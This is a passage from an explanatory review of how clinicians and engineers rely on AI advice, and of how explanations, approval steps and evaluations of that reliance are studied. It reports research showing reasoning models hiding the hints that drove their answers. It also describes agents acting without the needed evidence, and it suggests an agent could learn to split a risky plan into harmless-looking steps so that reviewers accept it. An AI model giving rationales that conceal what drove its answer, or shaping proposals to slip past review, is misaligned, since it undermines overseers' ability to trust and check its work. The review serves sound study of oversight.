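The four patterns may not be lasting habits, because each clinician made only three decisions with advice. A clinician who disagreed with the program all three times would count as ignoring it. Seniority did not seem to explain the differences, and both clinicians who relied on the program were senior doctors. All 24 clinicians worked in one hospital system.

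#### When half a plan is worse than either whole

Sivaraman and colleagues regard negotiation as the closest of the four to appropriate reliance, because these clinicians saw a range of reasonable actions and overrode the program for specific reasons. But negotiation also carries a risk, because the AI Clinician estimates the value of a combination of doses, not of each drug separately. If it recommends little fluid because a vasopressor will support the patient's blood pressure, a doctor who accepts the fluid dose but rejects the vasopressor may give a worse treatment than either the program's plan or their own.

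A system could reduce this risk by estimating the likely result of the changed plan. For example, Sivaraman and colleagues suggest comparing two treatments started together with the same treatments given one after the other. They also suggest recommending only a general strategy, such as fluid without a vasopressor, unless there is evidence that the exact dose matters. One of their displays already showed a score for each of five possible treatments. Several clinicians valued comparing outcomes, but three others worried that beginners would copy common mistakes because the display also showed how often doctors had chosen each treatment.

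### What an accept-or-reject measure misses

Suppose a doctor plans to give 500 ml of fluid in the next hour and no vasopressor. A program recommends 250 ml and a low dose of a vasopressor. The case is invented, but the doctor could respond in any of the ways that clinicians described:

| Final decision | What the advice changed |
|---|---|
| 250 ml of fluid and no vasopressor | The amount of fluid |
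| 500 ml of fluid and half the recommended vasopressor | The choice of drugs |
| 500 ml now, and the vasopressor in two hours if blood pressure stays low | The plan for later |
| A bedside test before any fluid | The order of the work |

A measure that counts only full agreement would record all four as rejections. It would also record an acceptance when the doctor had already planned the recommended treatment and the advice changed nothing. Such matches happen often. In Sivaraman and colleagues' study, clinicians' choices fully matched the program's in about 33% of cases when they had not seen its advice, and in 42% when they had.

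That small and uncertain increase does not show how else decisions changed. Without advice, 63% of decisions matched the choice of most senior doctors, compared with 50% with advice. The advice may have moved some clinicians away from the usual treatment without leading them to fully adopt the program's recommendation. Of the 36 decisions with advice that departed from the usual treatment, only six fully matched the recommendation. The drop from 63% to 50% was not statistically significant, so the spoken comments are better evidence of partial influence than these percentages.

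Even this study's answer form was too coarse to record much of the negotiation. For each of the two drugs, clinicians could only choose "increase", "decrease" or "unchanged". A clinician who wanted to give the recommended vasopressor two hours later would have had to enter "unchanged". Without the recordings, the researchers would have counted this as disagreement.

In the simulated ward, the difference between doctors' responses to safe and unsafe advice depended on how it was measured. Doctors said they would stop far more unsafe recommendations than safe ones, but Festor and colleagues also calculated how far each doctor moved from their first dose towards the recommended one, as a share of the distance between them. On that measure, safe and unsafe advice did not differ significantly. Vasopressor doses changed by an average of 0.08 units after unsafe advice and 0.01 after safe advice,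 partly because the unsafe advice was much further from normal practice. A doctor can refuse a dangerous dose and still prescribe more than they would have without seeing it. However, the doctors most influenced by unsafe advice tended to ask for a second opinion, so a senior colleague might have corrected many of these changes.

Researchers can measure how far a doctor's dose moves towards the recommended dose, but this measure misses decisions to wait or to do a bedside test. To capture those decisions, researchers need to record the doctor's plan before and after the advice appears, and the reason for each change.

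### Explanations that few clinicians opened

In all of these experiments, the explanation appeared on the screen whether or not the doctor wanted it. *How AI decision support influences antibiotic prescribing*, from CAMO-Net, a research network on antibiotic use, describes a study in which clinicians could choose whether to see the explanation. The network's British team gave 42 clinicians from 23 hospitals online vignettes and asked them to decide, with and without an AI system, when patients could switch from intravenous antibiotics to tablets.

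The clinicians opened the explanation in only 9% of the cases where one was available. That could be a sensible use of time if they did so when a recommendation surprised them. If they chose cases at random, they would have left most wrong recommendations unexamined. Either way, better explanations would make little difference to the other 91% of decisions unless the clinicians had a reason to open them.

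Clinicians made similar decisions with and without the system in most cases. CAMO-Net reports that they recognised and ignored incorrect advice, and interprets this as evidence against fears of over-reliance. The evidence would be stronger if correct advice had clearly changed their decisions, because clinicians who pay little attention to a system will also avoid its mistakes.

The advice did have a significant effect when it was cautious. Clinicians were more likely to follow a recommendation to continue intravenous treatment than one to switch. Switching in time can shorten hospital stays and prevent catheter infections, but according to *Optimising antibiotic switching via forecasting of patient physiology*, 19% of patients in England stay on intravenous antibiotics despite meeting the criteria for switching. If doctors follow a system mainly when it recommends waiting, it could work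 against its purpose by lengthening treatment overall, even if its recommendations are accurate on average.

### Rated usefulness and actual use

Developers often ask doctors whether they find explanations useful, but in several of these studies, the doctors' answers poorly predicted what they did.

The 86 doctors who prescribed for sepsis rated the explanations about 2 out of 5, and those who rated them higher did not follow the explained advice more closely. In the simulated ward, doctors rated the explanations 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4, but those who rated an explanation higher did not look at it more.

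The gap was even wider in the antidepressant study. Clinicians who were very familiar with machine learning rated the recommendations more useful than other clinicians did, but followed them less often. Those who described themselves as extremely familiar with it chose the recommended drug 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those not at all familiar. They also made less accurate choices and were more confident in them.

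Clinicians in that study rated bad recommendations as slightly less helpful than good ones (3.40 against 3.52 out of 5). Jacobs, Perlis and colleagues (2019) point out in *Integrating AI Recommendations into the Pharmacologic Management of Major Depressive Disorder*, an early report on the experiment, that the bad recommendations still lowered accuracy. They conclude that telling clinicians about a system's limits may not be enough.

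Sivaraman and colleagues' results are more mixed. Clinicians rated the advice 0.83 points higher on a seven-point scale when it came with a chart of important features, but they agreed with it about as often with or without the chart. The explained version always came after the plain one, so growing familiarity could account for some of the higher rating. Still, the ratings reflected a broad difference in how clinicians used the advice, with negotiators rating it 4.6 on average and the others 2.8.

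Doctors may also find explanations useful in ways that doses and eye movements do not measure. One clinician who ignored the program's advice said that it made them feel better about their own decision. Such reassurance can be valuable, at least when the decision is right. Eye movements are also an imperfect measure because a paragraph of text takes longer to read than a simple chart. To find out whether explanations change treatment, a developer still has to compare decisions made with and without them.

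### From vignettes to real wards

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of AI advice published up to May 2025, each with at least 30 health professionals. Surveys made up 26 of the studies, 17 took place in simulated settings, and only two took place in real clinical care. Three of the 45 concerned prescribing, and two measured how much the advice changed a number such as a dose.

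Vignettes could underestimate or overestimate how well doctors handle advice. Doctors reading a vignette can't see the patient or do the bedside tests they use to catch a program's mistakes, but they also don't have the interruptions and other patients that would leave them less time to think. A simulation restores some of the information available at the bedside, but the doctors in the mock ward made only one decision for each patient and never saw how the patient responded. In practice, a doctor can give some fluid, watch for an hour and then change the dose, which makes partial acceptance easier and less risky.

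Clinicians can also resist advice more strongly in real use, as did those who came to ignore alerts from Epic's sepsis program. Jackson and colleagues cite other deployments in which clinicians rejected advice that conflicted with their first judgement, and patients did no better as a result.

Many doctors say they would trust a system more if a clinical trial had shown that it helps patients. Sivaraman and colleagues point out that this is circular, because a trial can show a benefit only if doctors follow the advice often enough. The results are also harder to interpret when doctors negotiate with the system by changing parts of its advice. If they give the recommended vasopressor two hours late and with twice the recommended fluid, their patients receive a treatment that neither the system nor the doctors would have chosen alone. The trial could still show whether giving doctors the system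 improves survival, but it could show whether the system's own recommendations were good only if the researchers had recorded what the doctors changed.

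## Reviewing diagnoses and plans written by language models

The programs that advised those doctors calculated a dose and then described parts of the calculation. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, can write the problem explanation, the recommendation rationale and the plan as a single text. Developers call it an agent if it can also use other software, for example to search logs or restart a server, and an agent may carry out the plan as well.

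In the outage example, the system calculates its recommendation, so if the engineer changes one of the four losses, it recalculates using the new figures. A language model might also recommend rolling back and explain that the errors began just after the release. But if the engineer asked it to defend adding capacity, it could argue just as fluently for that, citing slow queries and busy customers. Because the model can argue well for either repair, a good argument for one is weak evidence that the repair is right. The argument may also have little to do with how the model reached its answer.

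*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes three qualities of explanations. An explanation is plausible if people find it coherent and understandable, useful if it helps them achieve their goals, and faithful if it reflects how the model reached its output. Readers can judge plausibility from the text alone, but not faithfulness.

### Testing whether the stated reasons drove the answer

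Researchers can't easily see how a model works out an answer, so they usually test faithfulness by changing something in the input, seeing whether the answer changes, and checking whether the stated reasons mention what they changed. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) gives a simple example. A small model picked the cartoon *Phineas and Ferb* from a list and gave the show's fame as its reason. The model picked the show in 30 out of 30 responses when it was at the top of the list, but in only 4 out of 30 when the researchers moved it to the end, though its fame hadn't changed.

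The most common version of the test plants a hint:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a professor's supposed opinion.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. Count how many of these came with reasoning that acknowledged the hint.

If the model switches to the hinted answer on 30 of 100 questions and acknowledges the hint in 12 of those, its faithfulness rate is 12/30, or 40%. The other 70 don't count, because the hint did not change the answer. As added precautions, *CRoS* (2026) uses only questions that the model first answered correctly and asks for open-ended answers, so the model is unlikely to give the hinted answer by luck.

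In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops Claude, applied the hint test to two reasoning models, which write out their intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than faithful ones, so a long chain of thought is not evidence of faithfulness. Training that rewarded right answers raised faithfulness a little and then stopped helping.

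Young repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 multiple-choice questions. Five types of written hint changed an answer 10,276 times in total. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, but the rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% depending on the model, and larger models were not consistently more faithful. It also depended on the hint:

| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged when it changed the answer |
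|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| The question's data file lists this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% |

The two hints that models acknowledged least are the most likely to occur during an outage, when engineers type their guesses into the chat and the model's own earlier diagnosis is still in it.

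These percentages depend heavily on the method used to judge acknowledgement. Another language model judged whether each chain of thought acknowledged the hint. A second method, which looked for keywords and sent unclear cases to a panel of three models, gave a rate of 82.6% instead of 69.7% overall, and 97.3% instead of 53.9% for the professor's opinion. Young also found a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, almost double the earlier 39%, and suggests that more explicit hints, a looser definition of acknowledgement and updates to the model could all have contributed. A developer who quotes a single faithfulness figure should therefore also state which hints and which judging method produced it.

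The final answer, which is the part users read, may be the least informative part of a model's output. By a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the models' chains of thought but in only about 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, it appeared in 93% of chains of thought and no final answers. Young interprets this as suppression. A simpler possible explanation is that the instructions asked for one option, and a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning before it. Either way, an engineer who reads only the summary of a diagnosis could easily miss what influenced it.

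#### Tests without planted hints

Planting a hint tests only whether a model hides that hint's influence, and real inputs contain many other influences. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for contradictions instead. If a model answers yes to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?", and gives a sensible argument each time, at least one of those arguments cannot have determined its answer. Models trained to reason at length did better on such tests but were still not entirely faithful. An engineer could run the same test by asking whether the release is a more likely cause than the database, then asking in a new conversation whether the database is a more likely cause than the release.

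Researchers can also ask the model to predict its own behaviour. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), a model gives an answer, then makes the smallest edit to the input that it predicts will change that answer. The researchers run the edited input to check the prediction. For example, a model that blames the release might claim that it would have blamed the database if the errors had begun an hour earlier. A reviewer can easily test that claim by changing the time in the incident report, but cannot test a claim like "I considered the timing carefully".

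Even comparing an agent's stated decision with its action can give misleading results. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) found that the measured rate of mismatches differed about tenfold between inferring the decision from phrases in the free text and reading it from an explicit label. Incident tools should therefore make the model enter its diagnosis and chosen action in fixed fields, which also saves the engineer from searching several paragraphs for them.

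### True claims in an unfaithful rationale

An unfaithful rationale can still contain true and useful claims. Suppose a colleague types "looks like the release to me" into the incident chat, and this makes the model more likely to blame the release. In its rationale, the model doesn't mention the colleague's message. It writes that the errors began just after the release and that the servers still running the old version are healthy. The engineer can check both claims without knowing how the model works. The first is true, but a 3-minute look at the old servers would show that the second is false.

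Conversely, a model may accurately report that it relied on a particular log when that log is out of date. For a decision about one outage, the truth of the claims matters more than their faithfulness, which is also Fok and Weld's view. Faithfulness matters more when a team uses the same model for many outages. A team that knows the model tends to adopt the first guess in the chat can withhold guesses until the model has given its diagnosis.

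A model's rationale can mislead even when every claim in it is true, because it can leave out evidence against the model's answer. An engineer who checks a rationale that cites only the timing of the errors will find no mistake, but the rationale omits the failures on the old servers, which outweigh the timing. The engineer also has to ask what evidence would count against the diagnosis and whether anyone has looked for it.

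### Finding the cause of a software failure

Language models are well suited to diagnosing software failures because much of the evidence is already text. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) describes an agent that helps engineers find the root cause of an incident in a cloud service. The engineer describes the problem in a chat window, and the agent forms hypotheses from technical documentation, system logs and measurements such as response times.

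The agent needs the documentation because, as *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026) explains, one failure can spread through many components. The component with the most errors may only be reacting to a fault elsewhere. The developers want the agent to work out how the components connect and trace the failure to its source. To test this, they script a fault, such as a changed network rule that stops two services from communicating, and give the agent matching tool results. They can check the agent's records to see whether those results led it to the scripted cause.

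#### High scores for wrong causes

Many evaluations assess only the final text. In *CloudIR-Bench* (2026), language models read reports of cloud incidents and predicted the root cause and the repair. They often left out critical technical details, repeated what was already in the report, or invented plausible causes. In one case, a configuration change in a load balancer, which distributes traffic among servers, prevented users from uploading files. The model correctly named file uploads as the affected function, but attributed the failure to a vague problem with a "backend service, API, or database".

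This answer still scored well because the scoring methods measured how many words and phrases it shared with the correct one. Incident descriptions often have the form "A due to B", where A is the symptom and B is the cause. A model can copy A from the report and get much of the score without identifying B. For example, "checkout errors due to the new release" and "checkout errors due to an overloaded database" share their first four words, but the problems need different repairs.

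A company that wants to know whether a diagnostic tool works should have its engineers grade the tool's answers on past outages. They should grade the affected component, the cause and the proposed repair separately, because an answer can identify the right component but get the cause and repair wrong.

#### Acting without the evidence

An agent can also reach the right result by luck, so a reviewer who checks only the result can miss a mistake in how the agent got there. *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that had to count the characters in two text files and set a support ticket's priority based on the counts. The agent ran the counting command on the folder instead of the files, so it never obtained the counts. It set the priority to 2 anyway, which happened to be correct because the files had 20 and 18 characters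 and neither exceeded the limit of 20.

*From Evidence to Action* (2026) studied this gap more systematically, with ten combinations of a model and the software that runs it. The models assessed actions well when given a finished description of the case. They did worse when they had to investigate and act themselves, often because they stopped investigating too early or acted too soon. In tasks with several actions, they also left prerequisites unmet or failed to finish.

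When the researchers withheld the decisive evidence, agents sometimes went ahead without it. A conflicting claim from the person making the request affected them more than missing evidence did. If an engineer objects to a diagnosis and the agent then changes it, the change does not confirm that the engineer was right, because the agent may have responded to the objection without finding anything new.

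### Reviewing a plan during the outage

Suppose an agent tells the engineer that the release is causing the checkout errors, because they began just after it and the old servers are healthy. It proposes to roll back and to add database capacity at the same time, as a precaution. The engineer has a few minutes to review this and could proceed as follows:

1. **Find the claim that the choice depends on.** The timing points to the release, but failing old servers would make adding capacity the better repair. The claim that they are healthy is therefore the one to check.
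2. **Look for the record behind it.** The agent's log of commands shows whether it ever queried the old servers. If it searched only the updated ones, or had no access to the others and got an empty result, then "healthy" just means that it found no errors.
3. **Check the old servers directly.** This takes 3 minutes and doesn't depend on the agent's account.
4. **Read the plan for conflicts and side effects.** The two repairs can't happen at once, because adding capacity restarts the database, which a rollback needs. The agent has also not mentioned that a rollback spoils recent orders.
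5. **Approve only as far as the next result.** The engineer can approve one repair and tell the agent to stop and report the error rate before doing anything else.

The engineer must also check any reason the agent gives for ruling something out. A classical planner can trace an impossible step to a rule in its model, as the fire chief's planner did, but a language model can write "the database cannot restart during a rollback" whether or not that is true of the shop's system.

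### Editing a plan and approving its steps

This kind of careful review requires people to notice what is wrong with a plan. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how well people do this with everyday tasks such as booking a flight or setting an alarm. The language model GPT-3.5-turbo wrote a plan in numbered steps, then turned each main step into one action in a simulated environment. The study divided its 248 participants into four groups. One group could edit the plan, another could approve or change each action before it happened, a third could do both, and the fourth could do neither.

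Three of the six plans were sound and three were flawed. In a currency task, for instance, the plan put two transactions into one step, so the agent carried out only one of them. In a travel task, the plan was sound but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. The table shows how often the final result was correct:

| What people controlled | Currency (flawed plan) | Alarm (sound plan) | Travel (sound plan, faulty action) | All six tasks |
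|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 95% | 6% | 54% |
| Each action | 0% | 89% | 23% | 53% |
| The plan | 10% | 75% | 3% | 47% |
| Both | 13% | 82% | 22% | 56% |

Control helped when people could intervene at the point where the error was. People could repair the currency plan only by splitting the step in two. Those who could only approve actions could not add the missing transaction, and none succeeded. In the travel task, people who could reject the wrong itinerary did better, but more than three-quarters of them still got a wrong result.

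People who could edit the plan also made all three plans that were already sound worse on average, and in the alarm task their edits significantly reduced the share of correct results. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People who took part in planning or execution were less confident about that stage and had to put in more effort.

#### Equal trust in sound and flawed plans

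The participants also said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct result. The figures from He and colleagues imply that people who couldn't edit the plans trusted flawed plans and sound plans each about 87% of the time, so they apparently could not tell them apart. All the plans had a clear structure and covered most of what the task required, and one participant wrote that the plans "looked fine".

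Of the 124 people who could control the actions, 114 changed at least one. They replaced the proposed action 445 times and gave the agent feedback before an action 91 times, or about 0.7 interventions per task. He and colleagues report no approval rate, but most tasks involved two to four actions, so people seem to have approved most actions as proposed. Approving them was not necessarily careless, because many of the actions were right.

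Models newer than GPT-3.5-turbo would make fewer of these mistakes. The remaining mistakes may be harder to spot, so the results on trust could still apply.

#### When an approval step is worth the delay

The value of an approval step depends on how often the reviewer catches mistakes. With the original figures, a rollback is the wrong repair in 40% of outages, and choosing it then adds 45 minutes. If the engineer catches a share q of these mistakes and never rejects a correct rollback, approval saves 0.4 × 45 × q = 18q minutes on average. A 3-minute approval step therefore saves more time than it takes only if q is above 1/6, or about 17%.

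People in the plan experiment distrusted only about 13% of the flawed plans, and they distrusted just as many sound ones. An engineer who did no better would save 2.3 minutes by catching mistakes but spend 3 minutes on the approval, and might also reject good rollbacks. An engineer who checks the old servers will do far better. For a harmless action, such as reading a log, approval is hardly ever worth the delay, and asking for it may teach people to approve without reading.

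### Experts who let an AI act or check its answer

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied people with much more expertise and motivation. In two quiz tournaments, 23 experienced players formed teams with 16 AI agents. On some questions, an agent could answer by itself unless its team muted it, and a wrong answer could lose the team points. On other questions, the players agreed on an initial answer before seeing suggestions from two agents, with explanations and confidence scores, and then gave a final answer.

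Muting is a decision about whether to let an agent act without review. The researchers estimate that muting agents raised the scores of eight of the nine teams. But 73% of the muting decisions came later than ideal, by which time the agent might already have lost the team points. People who wait for visible mistakes before they withdraw an agent's permission will do worse in jobs where the first mistake does serious harm.

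On the questions with suggestions, teams did better than either the players or the agents alone. By the researchers' count, teams missed 3.9% of the opportunities to benefit from a correct suggestion, and wrong suggestions misled them 1.7% of the time. Their adoption rate for AI answers ranged from 28% to 86%, so designers of other systems can't assume a typical approval rate, even for experts.

When players and agents disagreed, choosing the answer by the agent's confidence did about as well as chance. One question, for example, asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One agent described the right method but got the arithmetic wrong and answered carbon with 93% confidence. The other correctly answered nitrogen with 87% confidence.

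Agreement could be harmful too. When a player's first answer was wrong and one of the two agents gave the same answer, the rate of under-reliance rose to 64.5%. An engineer who suspects the release and gets the same diagnosis from a language model could be misled in the same way, especially if the model was given the engineer's guess. Players abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when explanations cited specific clues from the question, which the players could check for themselves.

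### Proposals that are good and easy to evaluate

Designers can also make the proposal itself easier to review. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, start from the observation that a programmer may reject a large improvement to their code because it would take too long to inspect, and accept a smaller one. Their model gives the probability that a person accepts a proposal as:

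P(accept) = σ(κ[ΔV − ρ g(d)])

ΔV is how much better the person would find the proposal's result than the current state. The distance d is how far the proposal departs from the current state, and g(d) is how hard a departure of that size is to evaluate. ρ is how much that difficulty matters to this person, and κ is how consistently they act on the balance of value and difficulty. The function σ turns the resulting number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%.

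Suppose that g(d) = d², ρ = 1 and κ = 0.2, and that an agent can propose one of two plans for the outage:

| | Five changes | Two changes |
|---|---|---|
| Value (minutes saved) | 20 | 12 |
| Difficulty of evaluation | 25 | 4 |
| Probability of acceptance | σ(−1) = 27% | σ(1.6) = 83% |
| Average saving | 5.4 minutes | 10 minutes |

The smaller plan saves more on average because the engineer is more likely to accept it. Under the formula, splitting up a large plan also reduces its total difficulty. Five separate changes have a total difficulty of 5 × 1² = 5, compared with 5² = 25 for all of them at once. But splitting is safe only if each change works without the others. Otherwise the engineer may stop halfway and end up with a worse system than before. The same problem arises when a doctor accepts only one of two doses that the program chose as a pair.

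#### What the model leaves out

In the formula, difficulty always makes people less likely to accept a proposal, but the maze experiments showed that people can also accept advice unchecked because it is hard to verify. The formula seems to suit a programmer who can freely ignore a suggestion better than an engineer who has to act quickly. For safety, a proposal should also be easy to reject when it is wrong, and training an agent only on which proposals people accept does not reward this. The agent could learn to present a risky plan as a series of small, harmless-looking steps.

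Zhu and colleagues tested the idea only on simulated users who behaved as the formula predicts. When evaluation was hard, their planner helped these users reach their preferred goal in 51.5% of runs, compared with 21.5% for a planner that learned about each user but looked only one step ahead. A planner that knew the user's preferences and limits from the start succeeded in 99%. When evaluation was easy, their planner had no advantage. These results show that taking difficulty into account can help if people behave as the formula predicts, but the simulations did not test whether people behave that way.

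In the model, an agent can also learn about a person's limits from what they reject, and the most informative proposals are ones the person will probably turn down. In the paper's example, the most informative proposal has only about a 17% chance of acceptance. Making such proposals might be a reasonable way to learn a writer's habits over many drafts, but in an outage each rejected proposal uses up minutes.

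### Removing a source and running the system again

A person who suspects that a recommendation depends on a misleading source could remove that source and see whether the recommendation changes. *Visible Reasoning* (Anbalagan, Nie and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype that shows a short rationale and ranks the sources behind the recommendation. The user can exclude a source with a click and run the agent again.

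In one demonstration, an agent gave career advice to a fictional mathematics graduate. Five sources covered his social media activity, academic record, projects, personality and the job market. The agent recommended becoming a policy analyst, and the prototype ranked social media first, with a score of 0.74. After the researchers excluded social media, the recommendation changed to data scientist. The user learns that the first recommendation depended on what the graduate watched and posted online, and can decide whether that is a good basis for choosing a career.

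In the prototype, a separate program ranks the sources by comparing the text of each one with the final answer and the agent's intermediate steps. The model isn't asked which sources it used, so an unfaithful rationale cannot distort the ranking. The scores measure similarity, however, and a source can resemble the answer without having affected it, as Anbalagan and colleagues acknowledge. The scores can also be very close together, as in an investment example where the four sources scored between 0.66 and 0.70. The researchers conclude that company finances drove the advice more than news did, but such small differences are weak evidence for that.

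Rerunning the agent with a source removed is a more direct test. In each of three demonstrations, removing the top-ranked source changed the answer more than removing the bottom-ranked one. The similarity between the old and new answers was 0.72 to 0.78 without the top-ranked source and 0.89 to 0.93 without the bottom-ranked one. But a language model can give different answers to identical inputs, so it helps to run the agent a few times with nothing removed to see how much the answer varies anyway.

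In the outage example, the engineer could exclude the record of when the errors began. That would leave only the history of past outages, which gives a probability of 0.25 for a faulty release. The expected loss would be 47.5 minutes for rolling back and 23.75 for adding capacity, so the recommendation would change. This shows that the original advice depended on the timing, but not that the timing is misleading, and an engineer who discarded it for that reason would lose good evidence. Excluding sources also can't reveal evidence that the system never had, such as data from the old servers.

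Twenty-five professionals who worked with AI and 25 students tried the prototype in guided sessions. Each then answered one thumbs-up or thumbs-down question about whether the ranked evidence had helped them "understand and trust" the recommendation. Forty-six of the 50 gave a thumbs-up, including all the professionals, but trust would be a poor outcome if the recommendation was wrong. The study had no comparison group and did not measure whether participants understood the recommendations better or made better decisions.

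The option to exclude sources could also make decisions worse. An engineer who is sure that the release is at fault could keep excluding sources until the agent's diagnosis matched, much as some pilots relaxed the criteria for diversion airports. A record of every run, including those the engineer discarded, would let a colleague see how the engineer got that diagnosis.

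## Testing whether explained recommendations improve decisions

Doctors' ratings of explanations poorly predicted what they prescribed, so users' approval is weak evidence that an explained recommendation helps. To find out whether it does, a company has to compare the decisions its engineers make with and without such recommendations.

### Designing a fair comparison

A test needs to separate the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the explanation. In the outage example, the shop could collect past outages whose causes it now knows and compare five arrangements:

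| Arrangement | What the engineer sees | What the result is for |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | Logs and measurements | Shows how well engineers do without help |
| System alone | Nothing, since no engineer takes part | Shows whether engineers add anything |
| Recommendation alone | "Roll back" | Shows what the bare advice is worth |
| Explanation alone | Evidence about each cause, with no recommended repair | Shows whether the reasons are enough |
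| Both | The recommendation and the evidence | Shows whether the reasons add to the advice |

The second arrangement needs no participants, because the shop can work out how long each outage would have lasted if it had simply done what the system recommended. The rest of the test could run as follows:

1. Choose the outages, and make sure that the system is wrong about a good number of them.
2. Assign engineers to the other four arrangements at random, and tell them all the same thing about the system's accuracy.
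3. Record each engineer's final plan and, where the design allows it, their plan before they saw any advice.
4. Score the action each engineer chose by the minutes of outage it would lead to, as well as by whether it matched the recommendation.
5. Some weeks later, give everyone new outages without the system.

The first step matters because errors are rare in a good system. If the system is right nine times in ten, a test with 20 typical outages will contain about two errors, which is too few to show how engineers handle them. The shop can add more errors, but must then weight the results by how often the system errs in use. Suppose engineers who see both the recommendation and the explanation choose the right repair 85% of the time when the system is right and 45% of the time when it is wrong. With the recommendation alone, they do so 92% and 25% of the time. If the system is wrong in half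 of the test cases, the explanation seems to help (65% correct against 58.5%). At the real error rate of one in ten, engineers do better with the recommendation alone (85.3% against 81%). Even the weighted figures are only estimates, because engineers who see many errors in a test may become more suspicious than they would be on duty.

Scoring the action gives credit for good decisions that differ from the advice. For example, checking the old servers first reduces the expected loss from 30 minutes to 19.2 minutes.

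The later test is needed because people can do well with a system but learn nothing from it, as in the nutrition quiz, or lose skills they already had. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how well people tell good AI advice from bad, and found that researchers rarely measure this loss of skill. Twenty of the experiments used people without relevant expertise. Thirteen measured over-reliance, but only 8 measured under-reliance. An experiment that measures only over-reliance will favour any design that makes people reject more advice, including good advice.

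### Counting both kinds of error

The over-reliance rate is the number of wrong recommendations that people accept, divided by all the wrong recommendations they receive. The under-reliance rate is the number of right recommendations they reject, divided by all the right ones. Suppose engineers choose between the two repairs in 100 test outages, see the system's recommendation and then make a final choice:

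| First choice | Recommendation | Final choice | Outages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 50 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 18 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 12 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 6 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 10 |

The system is wrong in 20 outages, and the engineers end up with the wrong repair in 14 of them, so the over-reliance rate is 70%. They reject 12 of the 80 correct recommendations, so the under-reliance rate is 15%.

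In 10 of the 14 outages behind the 70% over-reliance rate, the engineer had already chosen the wrong repair before seeing the advice. The recommendation changed a right choice into a wrong one in only four. Because the over-reliance rate counts both kinds of case, about half of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed use two measures that count only disagreements. When the first choice is wrong and the recommendation is right, relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which people switch to the recommendation, here 18 out of 30, or 60%. When the first choice is right and the recommendation is wrong, relative self-reliance is the share in which they keep their first choice, here 6 out of 10, also 60%.

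These measures require each person to answer before seeing the recommendation, and most of the reviewed experiments asked people to do so. But answering first is a form of cognitive forcing and can change how people treat the advice. If the shop plans to show recommendations immediately, a test in which engineers always answer first may make the system look safer than it will be in use.

### When the pair beats both of its members

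Complementary performance means that a person and a system together do better than either alone. In the invented test, the engineers' first choices were right in 60 outages, the system was right in 80, and the engineers' final choices were right in 74. The system helped the engineers, but the shop would have done better by following every recommendation.

The engineer and the system disagreed in 40 outages, and one of them was right each time. Both were right in another 50, so an engineer who always recognised which one to trust would have been right in 90. In the disagreements, the engineers resisted 6 of the system's 10 wrong recommendations and accepted 18 of its 30 right ones. To beat the system's total of 80 while still resisting those 6, they would have had to accept more than 24 of the right ones.

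*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had to report how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well they did together. To compare results across tasks, the researchers used Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a small correction.

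| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Together, against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Together, against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Against the better of the two, where people were better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Against the better of the two, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People usually did better with AI's help than without it, but on average people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The estimated gain over people working alone may be too high, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that researchers were more likely to publish experiments in which AI had helped. They found no such signs for the comparison with the better of the two.

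The last two rows suggest that people need to be good at a task to know when to accept advice about it. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and co-authors, who used the same design and an equally accurate AI for several tasks. When sorting pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they were right 90% of the time. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they were right 69% of the time. People who can barely recognise a fake review are probably no better at telling when the AI has misjudged one.

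The result also depended on the kind of task. When people chose from a fixed set of options, the combination did worse than the better of the two (g = −0.27). When they created something, such as a text or an image, it did slightly better (g = 0.19), though this gain was not significant by itself. The outage example involves both kinds of task, because the engineer can pick one of two repairs or write a new plan.

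#### The result on explanations

Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explaining the AI's answers nor showing its confidence made a significant difference to how well people and AI did together. They suggest that researchers put less effort into explanations and more into how people and AI divide the work. In over 95% of the systems they studied, the AI gave its input and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance, too few to show whether that works better.

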